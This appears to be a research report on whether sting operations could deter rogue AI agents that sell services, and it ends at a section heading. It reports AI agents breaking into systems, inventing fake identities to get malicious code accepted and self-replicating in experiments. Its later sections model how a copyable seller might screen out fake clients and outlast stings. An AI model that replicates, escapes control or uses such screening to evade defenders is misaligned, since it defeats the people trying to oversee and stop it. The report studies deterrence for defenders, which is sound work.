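# Can Sting Operations Deter Rogue AI Sellers That Can Be Copied?

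## What is a sting against a rogue AI seller, and what is it for?

A rogue AI agent is an AI system that runs outside any person's or company's control, on computing power it obtains for itself. If it rents servers, it has to pay for them, and one way to earn the money is to take paid contracts from strangers on the internet, for anything from writing code to breaking into a company's network. An agent that does this, alone or with copies of itself, is a seller. Most of its clients would presumably want ordinary work, legal or illegal. A few might want help with an attack meant to kill a great many people, and a seller that considers only the fee would have no reason to turn them away.

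In a sting, a defender poses as a client to catch a rogue AI seller, deter it or learn about it. The defender could be a police force, an intelligence service or a technology company's security team. Police have long run stings on human sellers of drugs, guns and bombs. Little or nothing has been published on stings against AI sellers, so this report has to draw on the economics of law enforcement, legal writing on AI agents and the record of stings in human markets.

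### How real the seller is

There is no known documented case of a rogue AI agent that keeps itself running by selling services. As of late 2026, several of the abilities it would need exist, but mostly in laboratories and mostly in separate systems.

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) dates the idea, which is older than the abilities it depends on, to May 2023. Google DeepMind and a number of AI scholars then described a loop they called self-proliferation, in which a system earns revenue, acquires resources, copies and improves itself, and then uses the larger number of copies to earn more. In 2024 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced a threat model, or account of how some harm could come about, called "rogue replication". According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*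 (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), it treats autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate class of threat. Selling is one way to acquire resources, and the one that a false client can interfere with.

*RepliBench*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), splits the problem into four testable things an agent would need to do: get hold of its own weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), install itself on new machines, obtain money or computing power, and hold on to its machines without coming back under human control. In the 2025 tests, models could rent cloud servers and handle cryptocurrency, and they had some success in talking simulated people out of money. They never passed the identity checks that financial firms run on new customers. These scores are now out of date, and UK AISI expected the identity-check result to improve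 quickly, but the list is still a useful way to sort later evidence.

Copying has improved fastest. Air and colleagues at Palisade Research told AI models to break into a server, install a working model there and start it running. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 29 of 36 (both counts leave out runs in which the model refused). In a separate trial, Air and colleagues gave a single prompt to a small open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) on a rented machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, the copy did the same to one in Finland, and the next copy reached India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no further human help.

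There are big caveats. The researchers instructed the models to replicate, planted one easy weakness in every target, and gave the targets no defences. The Claude models installed Qwen, an open-weight model, rather than copies of themselves, because they have no access to their own weights. Jeff Watkins, an AI consultant interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, thought it was not currently feasible for a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos to copy itself, given the resources it would take.

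On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published its own experiments on cheap consumer devices. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that a very large open-weight model called GLM-5.2 spread a much smaller model to all eight machines of a simplified test network in four of five trials. Models small enough to fit on the cheap devices could not complete the sequence by themselves. Anthropic said that no fully autonomous "rogue replicator" exists today, but warned that small models could become one by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices*. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the post, according to Geo News' *Anthropic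 warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026).

Whether an agent would act against its instructions is a separate question from whether it can copy itself, and the evidence on it comes from real incidents. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) collects those that came to light between May and September 2026. In July, about 1,200 agents running on an internal OpenAI model used a software repository as a message board, and about 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month, in tests that UK AISI ran with internet access deliberately switched on, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Some of them invented fake identities to persuade a real software maintainer to accept malicious code. A rogue AI seller would similarly need to deal with strangers under a false name and get them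 to trust it.

However, these agents ran on their developers' computers, worked on tasks that people had set, and sold nothing. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, said in Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* that they "did exactly what they were trained to do" inside badly secured test environments. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) sensibly distinguishes breaking into other people's systems and out of test environments, which AI agents have already done, from full escape, which remains hypothetical. A rogue seller would have to escape fully and then set up a business.

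In the summer of 2026, the security firm Symantec set up a decoy AI server to attract attacks and caught the closest thing to a self-funding agent. The malicious agent attacked the server, revealing its full instructions in the process. People had built this agent, so it was not rogue in the sense used here, and it stole computing power and login credentials rather than earning money from clients. But TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* quotes Symantec's view that the agent was designed to sustain itself, with each break-in able to provide resources for the next.

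That case points to a weakness in the scenario. An agent that can steal all the computing power it needs has no use for clients, so a false client can't affect it. It is unclear how much an agent could do on stolen machines. Anthropic's team joined 15 cheap television boxes together to run a mid-sized model and got 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second, or roughly a thousand words an hour, which is too slow to run much of a business. Stolen data-centre servers would be far better, but only until their owners noticed. Renting would probably give an agent a steadier supply, but it takes money. Stings are therefore relevant to agents that pay for their computing power, and no one knows how many of the rogue agents that may one day exist would do so.

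The lack of a documented case is also weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' test runs and reported three incidents in July. In August it found a fourth, from January, in a batch the first search had missed. If a company can overlook an incident in its own records for seven months, an agent running on rented servers under a false name could plausibly go unnoticed for longer.

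### Stings on human sellers

The Harvard law professor Bruce Hay wrote the standard economic account of stings, *Sting Operations, Undercover Agents, and Entrapment* (2005). He defines a sting as any effort by the authorities to encourage wrongdoing in order to punish the resulting offence. He uses "authorities" loosely, for anyone with the power to impose a penalty, so an employer who leaves cash lying about and fires whoever takes it is also running a sting. In some stings the undercover agent poses as a victim, roughly as Symantec's decoy did. In others the agent joins the deal as a buyer, supplier or accomplice. A defender trying to reach a seller would normally pose as a buyer.

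Hay opens with a sting against a bomb seller. In 1995, authorities investigating gangs in western Massachusetts heard about a man who traded pipe bombs for drugs or money, and concluded that he was Charles Nunez. They sent Jose Colon, a drug dealer who had agreed to cooperate, to tell Nunez that he wanted bombs to use on a rival gang. Nunez agreed. He shopped for parts with Colon and an undercover officer, boasted to them about earlier deals, and sold Colon nine bombs for $75. He got ten years in prison. The charge covered only the staged sale, and nobody ever proved the earlier deals.

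Nunez appealed and lost, and two points in the appeal court's opinion also apply to AI sellers. Nunez complained that the government had in effect created the crime. Selya (1998), in *United States v. Nunez*, answered that several sources had already told the police about earlier sales to gang members, and that the police had set up the sting to "confirm or refute" those reports. Nunez also objected to a longer sentence based on what the bombs were for, since bombs that the police had bought could never hurt anyone. Selya replied that the sentencing rule depended on the seller's state of mind, not on whether the plan could have worked. A sting can therefore establish what a seller is willing to do without anyone being harmed.

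Hay distinguishes two functions of a sting. He acknowledges that others had drawn this distinction before him, and adds an economic analysis of the two functions and how they conflict. The informational function is to find out who is committing offences, or would commit them given the chance. In the Nunez operation, for example, the police had heard a rumour and wanted to know if it was true. They kept the operation secret because it depended on Nunez trusting his customer. Police can also look for offenders they can't yet name. In Hay's example, agents pose as lawyers and offer bribes to randomly chosen judges to see which ones accept.

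The deterrent function works on sellers whom the police may never meet. Hay writes that if an illegal arms dealer knows some of his buyers are police, he will cut back his sales and may leave the business. He has to weigh the price offered against the chance that the buyer is an officer and what he would lose if so. Publicity helps with deterrence. Licensing boards warn liquor merchants that teenage agents will try to buy alcohol, and police forces announce that officers are posing as drug dealers on the streets. Such announcements would be absurd as a way of catching people, and Hay takes them as evidence that the aim is to frighten. A single sting can serve both functions, though the secrecy that helps police catch sellers tends to weaken deterrence.

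Hay gives two reasons for police to use stings rather than wait for a crime and then investigate it, and both apply especially strongly to a contract for mass killing. The buyer and seller both want the deal, so neither will report it, and for some crimes an arrest afterwards comes too late to be of any use. Hay also warns that a sting may entrap someone by tempting him into an offence he would never otherwise have committed, in which case the police have spent their effort on a harmless person. The jury in the Nunez case considered an entrapment defence and rejected it.

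### What changes when the seller is software

Prison kept Nunez out of the bomb trade for ten years, whether or not it changed his mind or other sellers heard about it. An AI seller can't be imprisoned, but a defender who catches one can perhaps seize its money, close its accounts or get its server switched off. If none of that is possible, the defender may still learn something from the sting. That is why the definition used here includes approaches made only to learn, while Hay's requires an intention to punish.

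Copying makes a bigger difference, because a sting catches only one instance, meaning one running copy of a model with its own memory and task. Air and colleagues point out that a defender cannot contain a self-spreading agent at any single place and would have to disable every copy. If the other copies keep taking contracts, the seller stays in business after the sting.

How much that loss matters to the seller depends on whether the copies have the same goals. Here, a fleet means all the instances that share the same goals and would count one another's success as their own. Air and colleagues' chain from Canada to India comes close to showing how a fleet might arise, since every new copy had the same weights and received the same prompt. But when Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a server, it left a different company's model running there. And about 500 of the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents on the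 message board in July took no part in the attack, though we can't tell why from the count alone. A copy with separate interests would stand to lose everything in a sting, much as Nunez did. If an instance belonged to a fleet, nearly everything it was working for could continue after it was caught and shut down.

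## How does the expected-penalty model work?

A seller deciding whether to take a job has to consider the fee, the cost of the work, the chance that the client is a defender, and what it would lose in a sting. Economists' standard way of combining these goes back to Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968).

In the Minneapolis Fed's *Interview with Gary Becker*, Becker recalls driving to an exam at Columbia University, which had no faculty parking. He could pay for a space in a lot a couple of blocks away, or park illegally and risk a ticket. As he walked to the exam, he realised that if he was working out his chances of getting caught, the police must be working them out too, since they wouldn't want to spend all their time looking for illegally parked cars.

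Becker assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility (how much the possible outcomes are worth to the person, weighted by their chances) is higher than that of anything else they could do with their time. Let Y be the income from the offence, p the chance of punishment, f the size of the punishment in money, and U the utility of a given sum. Then:

expected utility = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

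For a risk-neutral offender, who cares only about the average outcome, this comes to Y − pf, where pf is the expected penalty. If the offender would otherwise earn nothing, the offence is worthwhile when Y is greater than pf. Only the product matters, so a small chance of a large penalty can deter as well as a large chance of a small one. *Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) gives the example of a $4,000 fine with a 25% chance of detection and a $10,000 fine with a 10% chance, which both have an expected penalty of $1,000.

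Becker thought this approach could do without special theories of criminal psychology. In his account, people become criminals because their benefits and costs differ from other people's, not because their basic motivation does. This makes the model easier to apply to software, but it doesn't show that software would weigh those benefits and costs.

### Adding stings

In Becker's model, offenders commit a real crime and may get caught afterwards. In a sting there is no real crime, and whether the offender gets caught depends on whether the customer is undercover. *Criminal Solicitation, Entrapment, and the Enforcement of Law* (Miceli, 2005) adds stings to the theory.

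His running example is a person looking for drugs at one of n places where dealers hang out. On a given night there is a real dealer at x of them. The police then add y officers disguised as dealers, and the buyer picks one of the n + y places at random. Three things can happen:

- With chance (n − x)/(n + y), the buyer finds nobody and goes home with nothing.
- With chance y/(n + y), the buyer meets an officer and suffers a sanction worth s.
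- With chance x/(n + y), the buyer meets a real dealer and gains g, but faces a further chance p of getting caught later, so this outcome is worth g − ps on average.

Multiplying each payoff by its chance and adding them up gives the expected return from looking for drugs:

[x(g − ps) − ys] / (n + y)

The buyer goes ahead if this is at least zero, which requires x(g − ps) to be at least ys. Dividing by x and rearranging gives Miceli's condition:

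g ≥ (p + y/x)s

The result does not depend on n. Empty street corners make a search less likely to succeed, but Miceli assumes that searching is free, so they don't affect whether a search is worth trying.

The same condition applies to a seller looking for clients, if x is the number of genuine clients and y the number of stings. Suppose a seller has ten genuine clients and one sting, would lose $900,000 if caught, and has no chance of getting caught after a genuine contract. These figures and all those below for AI sellers are invented. Then y/x is 0.1, and the seller should refuse any contract worth less than $90,000. A second sting would raise that minimum to $180,000, and a third to $270,000.

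It is natural to describe stings by their share of all clients, q, but Miceli's condition contains their ratio to genuine clients. The two are easy to convert. By definition, q = y/(x + y), so the share of genuine clients is 1 − q = x/(x + y). Dividing one by the other gives:

q/(1 − q) = y/x

Deterrence rises in proportion to the odds of a sting, q/(1 − q), where q is the share of clients that are stings. The same increase in q therefore has a much larger effect when q is already high. Raising q from 10% to 20% increases the minimum acceptable gain by about 0.14 times the sanction, while raising it from 80% to 90% increases it by five times the sanction. The larger effect takes proportionally more stings. With ten genuine clients, the first change takes between one and two extra stings, and the second takes 50.

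Hay's simpler rule is that an offender refuses if the probability of a sting exceeds the gain divided by the penalty. If the gain is a tenth of the penalty, he writes, at least 10% of offers have to be stings. Using odds, the exact figure is one in eleven, or 9.1%. Hay's rule is close when penalties are large but inaccurate when they are small. If the gain equals the penalty, his rule requires every client to be a sting, while the exact answer is half. If the gain is larger than the penalty, his rule wrongly implies that deterrence is impossible. The error matters for a seller that can be copied, because it may have very little to lose.

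### Work and deposits

Miceli assumes that an offender caught in a sting gains nothing from it. A seller of services might well gain something, because it can ask for part of the fee in advance. It will also have spent money on the job before finding out who the client was. Both the advance payment and the spending are easy to add to the model.

Let G be the total fee from a genuine client, including a deposit d that the seller keeps even if the client turns out to be a defender. Let w be the cost of doing the work and S the sanction. Refusing a contract gives the seller a payoff of zero. Let p be zero at first, so that only stings can catch the seller.

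- A genuine client is worth G − w.
- A sting is worth d − w − S.
- The expected payoff from accepting is (1 − q)(G − w) + q(d − w − S).
- Multiplied out, this is G − w − qG + qw + qd − qw − qS.
- The two qw terms cancel, because the seller does the work either way, which leaves G − w − q(G + S − d).
- Setting this to zero and solving for q gives the break-even sting share:

q* = (G − w) / (G + S − d)

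The top of the fraction is the seller's profit from a genuine client, and the bottom is how much worse a sting is for the seller than a genuine client. If the share of stings is higher than q*, the seller does better by refusing. The break-even number of stings per genuine client is (G − w)/(S + w − d), which is the profit from one genuine client divided by the loss from one sting.

The table below applies this to a $100,000 contract that costs $5,000 to carry out.

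| Sanction (S) | q* with no deposit | Stings per genuine client, no deposit | q* with a $20,000 deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $900,000 | 9.5% | about 0.1 | 9.7% |
| $100,000 | 47.5% | about 0.9 | 52.8% |
| $500 | 94.5% | about 17 | no share deters |

If the seller has $900,000 to lose, a defender needs to send roughly one sting for every ten genuine clients. If it has $500 to lose, the defender needs to send more than 170. The number of stings needed therefore depends on S, the amount the seller has to lose, and S depends largely on how much of the seller survives when one instance is caught.

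From the top row to the bottom, the sanction S shrinks by a factor of 1,800, but the number of stings needed grows by a factor of only about 165. The number grows more slowly because the seller wastes $5,000 of work on every sting, however little else it loses.

Stings can deter even a seller that has nothing to lose. If S and d are both zero, the formula becomes q* = 1 − w/G, which is 95% in this example. At that point there are 19 stings for each genuine client, and the seller spends $95,000 on worthless jobs to earn a $95,000 profit on a real one. With any more stings, it would lose money. For a human specialist whose time on the same job was worth $50,000, that point would come at one sting per genuine client. For an AI system that could do the job for $100, it would come at 999. Cheap labour is one of the main advantages an AI seller would have, and it makes this kind of deterrence very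 expensive.

If the deposit d is at least S + w, the seller loses nothing by dealing with a defender, so no share of stings will deter it. With a $500 sanction, a deposit of $5,500 is enough. With a $20,000 deposit, the seller makes $14,500 from every sting, and the defender is paying for a rogue AI agent's servers. Deposits matter much less when the sanction is large. To cover a $900,000 sanction, the seller would need $905,000 in advance for a $100,000 job. Even full payment in advance would only raise q* from 9.5% to 10.6%.

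Genuine clients can also weaken the effect of stings, by offering more money. Hay points out that real traders may sweeten their offers to make up for the presence of fake ones, in which case the authorities have to add more fakes. Solving the break-even condition for the fee shows how much more a client would have to pay:

G = (w + q(S − d)) / (1 − q)

With no stings, the seller would accept anything above its $5,000 cost. If a fifth of its clients are stings, its minimum price rises to $231,250 when it has $900,000 to lose, but only to $6,375 when it has $500 to lose. Stings therefore act as a surcharge on genuine clients, which might price out a small group with little money but which a rich client could pay.

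### Keeping the seller busy

Miceli finds two benefits in stings, deterrence and what he calls diversion. Diversion means that an offender who is dealing with an undercover officer isn't committing a real crime at the time. It works even if the offender has never heard of stings or doesn't mind getting caught. While Nunez was making bombs for a police informant, for example, he was presumably not making them for a gang.

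The two benefits fit together in Miceli's formula for the social cost of crime. Leaving out the cost of the stings themselves, and taking the punishment to be a fine, the expected cost from one potential offender is:

(chance the offender isn't deterred) × x/(n + y) × (h + c)

Here h is the harm done by a real crime and c is the cost of catching the offender afterwards. Adding stings lowers the first term through deterrence. It also lowers the second, because those who carry on are less likely to find a real opportunity. For example, suppose there are 20 street corners, ten of them with real dealers, and the police place officers on five new corners. A buyer's chance of finding a real dealer falls from 50% to 40%, and their chance of meeting an officer is 20%. Half of the buyers who meet an officer would otherwise have found a real dealer, and the other half would have found nobody. Stings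 divert more crime when offenders can easily find a real opportunity.

If h is the harm from a successful attack on a city, diversion could be very valuable even if it only slightly lowers the chance that the seller finds a genuine client. But the result depends on Miceli's assumption that each offender makes one search in a given period. Unlike a person, who can only be in one place at once, a seller made of software can start another copy to make a second search.

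Suppose ten genuine clients and ten stings approach a seller in a month. Each instance can handle one contract a month, and the seller can't tell the two kinds of client apart. If the seller has one instance, the stings cut its chance of serving a genuine client from 100% to 50%. If it has ten instances, they cut the average number of genuine clients it serves from ten to five, and if it has 15, from ten to 7.5. A seller with 20 instances serves everyone, so the stings divert none of its work from genuine clients.

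By then the stings only cost the seller money. It has to run ten extra instances for ten clients who will never pay the full fee, and w already includes that expense. If w is small, the stings are a small nuisance. Copying can also be quick, as it was in the Palisade Research experiment.

However, every extra instance needs a computer to run on. If the seller has room for only ten instances and can't rent or steal more computers, the stings in this example still divert half of its work. The shortage also strengthens deterrence, because an instance that works for a defender can't do something else, and w should include the profit it gave up. If the instance could have earned $20,000 from safe, ordinary programming in the same time, w rises from $5,000 to $25,000. With a $500 sanction and no deposit, q* then falls from 94.5% to 74.6%, and the defender needs about three stings per genuine client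 instead of 17. If the seller can rent another server and do both jobs, w goes back to $5,000.

So a defender who makes it harder for rogue agents to obtain computing power would also make stings work better. The size of the improvement depends on how much of its computing power the seller is already using, because a seller with idle servers loses almost nothing by running another instance, even if it can't get more servers.

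Diversion lasts only as long as the job, so it also differs from what Polinsky and Shavell call incapacitation, a sanction that prevents the offender from doing further harm, as prison did with Nunez.

### What has to be true for the formula to hold

The formula sets p to zero. This is a cautious choice for a defender, because it leaves the stings to do all the deterring. If there is some chance of catching the seller after a genuine contract, fewer stings are needed. The break-even share becomes:

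q* = (G − w − pS) / (G + (1 − p)S − d)

With a $900,000 sanction, no deposit and a 5% chance of getting caught later, q* falls from 9.5% to 5.2%. If that chance is above about 10.6%, the seller should refuse the contract even if there are no stings. With a $500 sanction, a 5% chance of getting caught adds an expected penalty of $25, which hardly matters. Miceli argues that police who use stings should also pursue real offences harder than they otherwise would, because stings leave fewer real offenders and make it cheaper to catch a larger fraction of them.

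Refusing also has to keep the seller safe. Miceli considers what happens if stings sometimes lead to the punishment of people who weren't looking for a crime to commit. He lets θ stand for their risk as a fraction of the risk run by people who were looking, and the condition becomes:

g ≥ [p + (y/x)(1 − θ)]s

False arrests weaken deterrence because they reduce the advantage of staying honest. In human courts, the entrapment defence gives some protection against this. A defender that shut down every rogue AI agent it found, whether or not the agent agreed to the contract, would undermine the deterrent, though doing so could be sensible for other reasons. Suppose a seller that refuses a sting loses half as much as one that accepts. With S at $900,000, q* then rises from 9.5% to 17.3%. If refusing offers no protection, S no longer affects the decision and q* is 95%, the same as for a seller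 with nothing to lose.

The loss also has to matter to whoever decides to take the contract. In Miceli's model, when the punishment is a fine, the best fine is everything the offender owns, which is also the most a fine can take. Polinsky and Shavell write that when a court fines an employee who can't afford to pay, the employee and the employer together escape part of the penalty, which weakens deterrence. They recommend fining the employer instead. A caught instance may be in a similar position to the employee. If it has $500 in its account and the rest of the fleet has $5 million elsewhere, a defender who can reach only the instance can take only $500. If the instance was acting for the fleet, S is likely to be close to $500 too.

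The model assumes that sellers are risk-neutral for convenience, and this can noticeably change the results. If a seller owns $1 million and values its wealth by the square root of the amount, a common textbook way to represent dislike of risk, its break-even share for the $100,000 contract with a $900,000 sanction and no deposit is 6.3% rather than 9.5%. A seller that enjoyed risk would have a break-even share above 9.5%. Becker noted a widespread belief that offenders respond more to the chance of conviction than to the severity of the punishment, which in his theory means they like risk, at least within the range of punishments they face. He cited statistical work by Smigel and Ehrlich on seven American felonies that usually found the same pattern. If AI sellers were like these offenders, the break-even shares given here would be too low.

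Finally, the formula assumes the seller knows q. In practice, a seller would have to guess it, and Polinsky and Shavell stress that behaviour depends on the perceived chance of a sanction rather than the actual one. In their example, an authority raises the chance of detection from 10% to 15%, but offenders take at least a year to notice, so the extra enforcement might not deter many people at first.

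A risk-neutral seller deciding on a single contract needs only its average estimate of q, because the expected payoff falls in a straight line as q rises. Uncertainty about q therefore doesn't necessarily make the seller more cautious. If it thinks q is equally likely to be 5% or 35%, it should act as though q were 20%. With $900,000 to lose, it would refuse the contract, even if the true figure was 5% and accepting would have been profitable. A defender could therefore deter this seller without running any stings, as long as the seller believed that 20% of its clients were defenders. Even hundreds of stings might deter nobody if sellers didn't know about them.

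## How large could the sting share be, and what would a seller believe?

A small number of stings can make up most of a market that has very few genuine clients. Suppose three clients a year try to hire a rogue AI agent for an attack meant to kill many people, and defenders pose as such clients 27 times. The sting share is 27 out of 30, or 90%. In a drug market with 1,000 genuine buyers, police would need 9,000 fake ones to reach the same share. These figures are invented, as are the others for AI sellers in this section.

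By the break-even formula, a seller with $900,000 to lose should refuse all these contracts if it expects even one sting a year alongside the three genuine clients. A seller with $500 to lose should refuse once it expects about 52 a year, which one national agency could probably run.

However, the defender doesn't know how many genuine clients there are. If there were 30 rather than three, the same 27 stings would make up only 47% of the total. What matters to a seller is the share of approaches that are stings, so the figure would also be 47% if three genuine clients each contacted ten sellers while each sting reached only one.

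The 90% figure also assumes that the seller can tell a request for help with mass killing from its other work. If it has thousands of ordinary clients, stings are a tiny fraction of its business, and it would refuse only the requests that resemble them. A client who really wanted help with mass killing but hid the purpose of the job would seem like an ordinary client, so this kind of sting would not deter the seller from helping.

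### The record of nuclear smuggling

The closest human comparison is the trade in stolen nuclear material after the Soviet Union collapsed. Thieves and middlemen offered strangers something that very few people both wanted and could use, and police posed as buyers.

Potter and Sokova (2002), in *Illicit Nuclear Trafficking in the NIS*, reviewed the most serious well-supported cases involving plutonium or highly enriched uranium, the materials used in nuclear bombs. They discuss ten from 1992 to 1995, and write that the purchasers in most cases were undercover police or intelligence agents. But their table describes only three of the ten as stings, two in Germany and one in Moscow. In most of the others, the authorities got a tip-off, noticed that material was missing or found it by chance. The table doesn't identify a genuine buyer in any of the ten cases, so all the identified buyers were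 part of stings, but three buyers are too few to estimate what share of all buyers were.

A larger set of cases comes from a University of Salzburg database that combines official reports with news stories. Zaitseva and Steinhäusler (2014), in *Nuclear Trafficking Issues in the Black Sea Region*, found 130 cases between 1991 and 2012 in which the smugglers were trying to make money. Police and intelligence agencies intercepted 118 of them, or 91%, and border guards intercepted the other 12. The sting share could be lower than 91%, because police can also catch a smuggler through surveillance or an informant, without sending a false buyer. But Zaitseva and Steinhäusler write that smugglers usually get caught by officers posing as buyers.

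The buyers who weren't police often seem to have been resellers, rather than the end-users a defender would fear most. Zaitseva (2007), in *Organized Crime, Terrorism and Nuclear Trafficking*, examined 40 cases from 2001 to 2005 that appeared to involve organised groups. Several of the arrests came from stings. In over 80% of the cases, nobody could determine where the material was going or who would use it, and the authorities didn't identify an end-user in any of the 40. Zaitseva thinks that in many cases there probably wasn't one. Groups sold the material to one another, each hoping to resell it at a higher price, until the last group couldn't find a buyer or sold it to an undercover agent. If we exclude buyers who only wanted to resell the material, the sting share may have been very high.

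All these figures are biased towards overstating the sting share. According to NTI's *Illicit Trafficking*, when authorities detect smuggling, the suppliers almost always still have the material, so little is known about anyone further along the chain. A successful sting produces an arrest and usually a news story, while a successful sale to a genuine buyer may leave no trace. Suppose half of a market's 100 buyers are undercover officers. If 80% of the officers but only 10% of the genuine buyers are recorded, the records will contain 40 officers and five genuine buyers. A researcher using those records would estimate the sting share at 89% instead of 50%.

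Correcting for this would require an independent measure of the hidden trade. Zaitseva points out that researchers can estimate drug smuggling from consumption and car smuggling from reported thefts, but many states keep poor or secret accounts of their nuclear material. If a buyer obtained some, others might find out only when the buyer used it.

A few buyers seem to have been genuine. *Nuclear Smuggling Chains* (Zaitseva and Hand, 2003) drew on about 700 incidents of all kinds. In one, from 1993, Turkish police seized 2.5 kilograms of natural uranium and arrested three Iranian secret service agents, who were likely the buyers. In another, from 2001, Moscow police broke up a sale of radioactive caesium, confiscated a $250,000 down payment, and said the buyers came from a Middle Eastern country. Undercover officers were probably a large share, and perhaps most, of the strangers offering to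 buy bomb material in Europe in the early 1990s, but nobody has the data to give a figure.

### Why sellers kept coming

Arrests didn't end the trade. In 2003, Georgian border guards caught an Armenian man with about 170 grams of highly enriched uranium. He spent two years in prison and, according to Zaitseva and Steinhäusler, reappeared in 2010 as a supplier of the same material. In Moldova, the FBI and local police completed four stings in five years against smugglers who sought out enemies of the West as buyers, according to The Times of Israel's *Nuclear smugglers sought terrorist buyers*. Investigators still didn't know whether the gangs had also sold material to real terrorists, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported in 2015.

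More recently, Takeshi Ebisawa, an alleged Japanese gangster, pleaded guilty to conspiring to traffic nuclear materials after offering uranium and plutonium to American agents he believed represented Iran. Robert Kelley, a veteran of the American nuclear weapons complex, told Trimmer in an interview for the research institute SIPRI that the supposed buyer in such cases is often a government agency. Kelley had the impression that Ebisawa mainly dealt in drugs and guns, and that the uranium was an afterthought.

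It's hard to tell from recorded cases whether stings deterred other sellers. Germany ran many stings in the early 1990s, and banned them in 1996 after a parliamentary inquiry into one that had brought 363 grams of plutonium to Munich on a passenger flight. Recorded incidents worldwide fell by about half in 1996 and 1997. Zaitseva and Steinhäusler attribute the fall to the end of the German stings. In her earlier article, Zaitseva suggested that traffickers may have been afraid of getting caught, or may have realised that Europe had never had a real nuclear black market. The number of sellers might not have fallen, since German police were no longer finding them by posing as buyers.

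Even if many people kept selling despite a high sting share, this wouldn't prove that stings can't deter. A seller who expects a huge gain and a light punishment has a high break-even share, so selling may make sense even if most buyers are police. Two Ukrainians caught with 11 kilograms of uranium in 1998 had hoped to get $1.5 million to $2 million for it. Leonid Smirnov, a technician who stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992, was given three years' probation by a Russian court.

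Many of the sellers also knew almost nothing about the market. Zaitseva and Hand describe a butcher in St Petersburg who kept his uranium in the refrigerator so it wouldn't spoil. He and two accomplices apparently offered samples at weekly markets. They had probably never considered what fraction of their customers would be police.

By contrast, none of the known thieves of bomb material were senior managers or scientists. Zaitseva and Hand suggest that such people may have realised how hard it would be to find a buyer, had stronger morals or better pay, or used more sophisticated methods that kept them out of the records. An AI seller might know more about the market than the butcher did, and if so, the recorded smugglers are a poor guide to how it would behave.

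### What the seller believes

Suppose the true sting share is 90%, but a seller with $900,000 to lose thinks it is 5%. The seller's break-even share for the $100,000 contract in the previous section was 9.5%, so the threat of a sting doesn't deter it and it accepts. The defender has a good chance of catching the seller, which will lose about $805,000 per contract on average.

Publicity might correct the seller's estimate, but coverage of nuclear smuggling also encouraged some people to try it. According to Zaitseva and Hand, newspaper stories gave Smirnov and many other thieves the idea of stealing nuclear material, partly by exaggerating what it was worth. A story about a sting tells readers that the buyer was a police officer, but also that somebody offered a lot of money for uranium. A reader who remembers only the offer may raise their estimate of the gain but not of the risk. An announcement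 aimed at AI sellers would therefore need to emphasise how many apparent clients are fake.

The sting share would also need to be credible. *Sting Operations on Corruption Networks* (Pal, 2024), an undergraduate thesis, models stings against bribery in an organisation. A law enforcement agency announces the probability that anyone at a given level is an undercover agent, and people then decide whether to offer or accept bribes. If the announcement stops bribery, the agency has no reason to keep paying for undercover agents, so it removes them and bribery returns. Pal deals with this by assuming that the agency must keep to the probability it announced.

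A real defender can't assume this. An AI seller that understood the defender's incentives might suspect that the stings had stopped or had never existed, and secrecy makes it hard to prove otherwise. The defender could publish some completed operations as evidence, but these would show only how many sellers it had caught. Even with an honest count of stings, the seller would have to guess the number of genuine clients to estimate the sting share.

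A fleet might learn about the stings from its own losses. If 30 of its instances took contracts for mass killing and 27 disappeared soon afterwards, the remaining instances could estimate the share of stings fairly well without any announcement. Most human smugglers don't have such a record. But servers also fail and accounts get closed for other reasons, so a fleet that had lost one or two instances couldn't infer much from that. If the defender left caught instances running to watch them, even a large fleet might notice nothing.

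### Screening

A seller can also try to screen out stings. Suppose its pool contains 50 genuine clients and 50 stings, and its screen passes 90% of the genuine clients and 30% of the stings. That leaves 45 genuine clients and 15 stings, so the sting share falls from a half to a quarter, but the seller has also turned away five genuine clients.

The general rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the number of stings per genuine client:

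odds after screening = odds before screening × (fraction of stings that pass ÷ fraction of genuine clients that pass)

Here the second term is 0.3/0.9, or one-third, so the defender needs three times as many stings to have the same effect on the seller's decision. In the example with three genuine clients and 27 stings, the odds fall from nine to three, and the share falls from 90% to 75%. The defender would need 81 stings to bring it back to 90%.

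Screening's effect on deterrence depends on how close the seller is to its break-even point. A seller with $100,000 to lose has a break-even share of 47.5%, so without a screen it should refuse a contract from a pool that is half stings. With the screen, it should accept any client who passes, unless stings make up more than about 73% of the original pool. For a seller with $900,000 to lose, a pool that is one-quarter stings is still far too dangerous. These results assume that screening is free and that the seller risks nothing by talking to a false client before turning them away.

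AI models sometimes detect that a situation is artificial, which could make an AI seller's screen better than this one. The defender can make its approaches more convincing, but each sting would then presumably take more time and money.

Screening also affects how we should read the nuclear record, because sellers who were good at spotting police would rarely appear in it. In the late 1990s, when confirmed cases had almost stopped, some analysts thought the amateurish market visible to police might be a poor guide to a more sophisticated, hidden one. Potter and Sokova write that a handful of later cases gave this view some support, though there was still no clear evidence of a well-developed market in bomb material.

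### Clients the defender can't imitate

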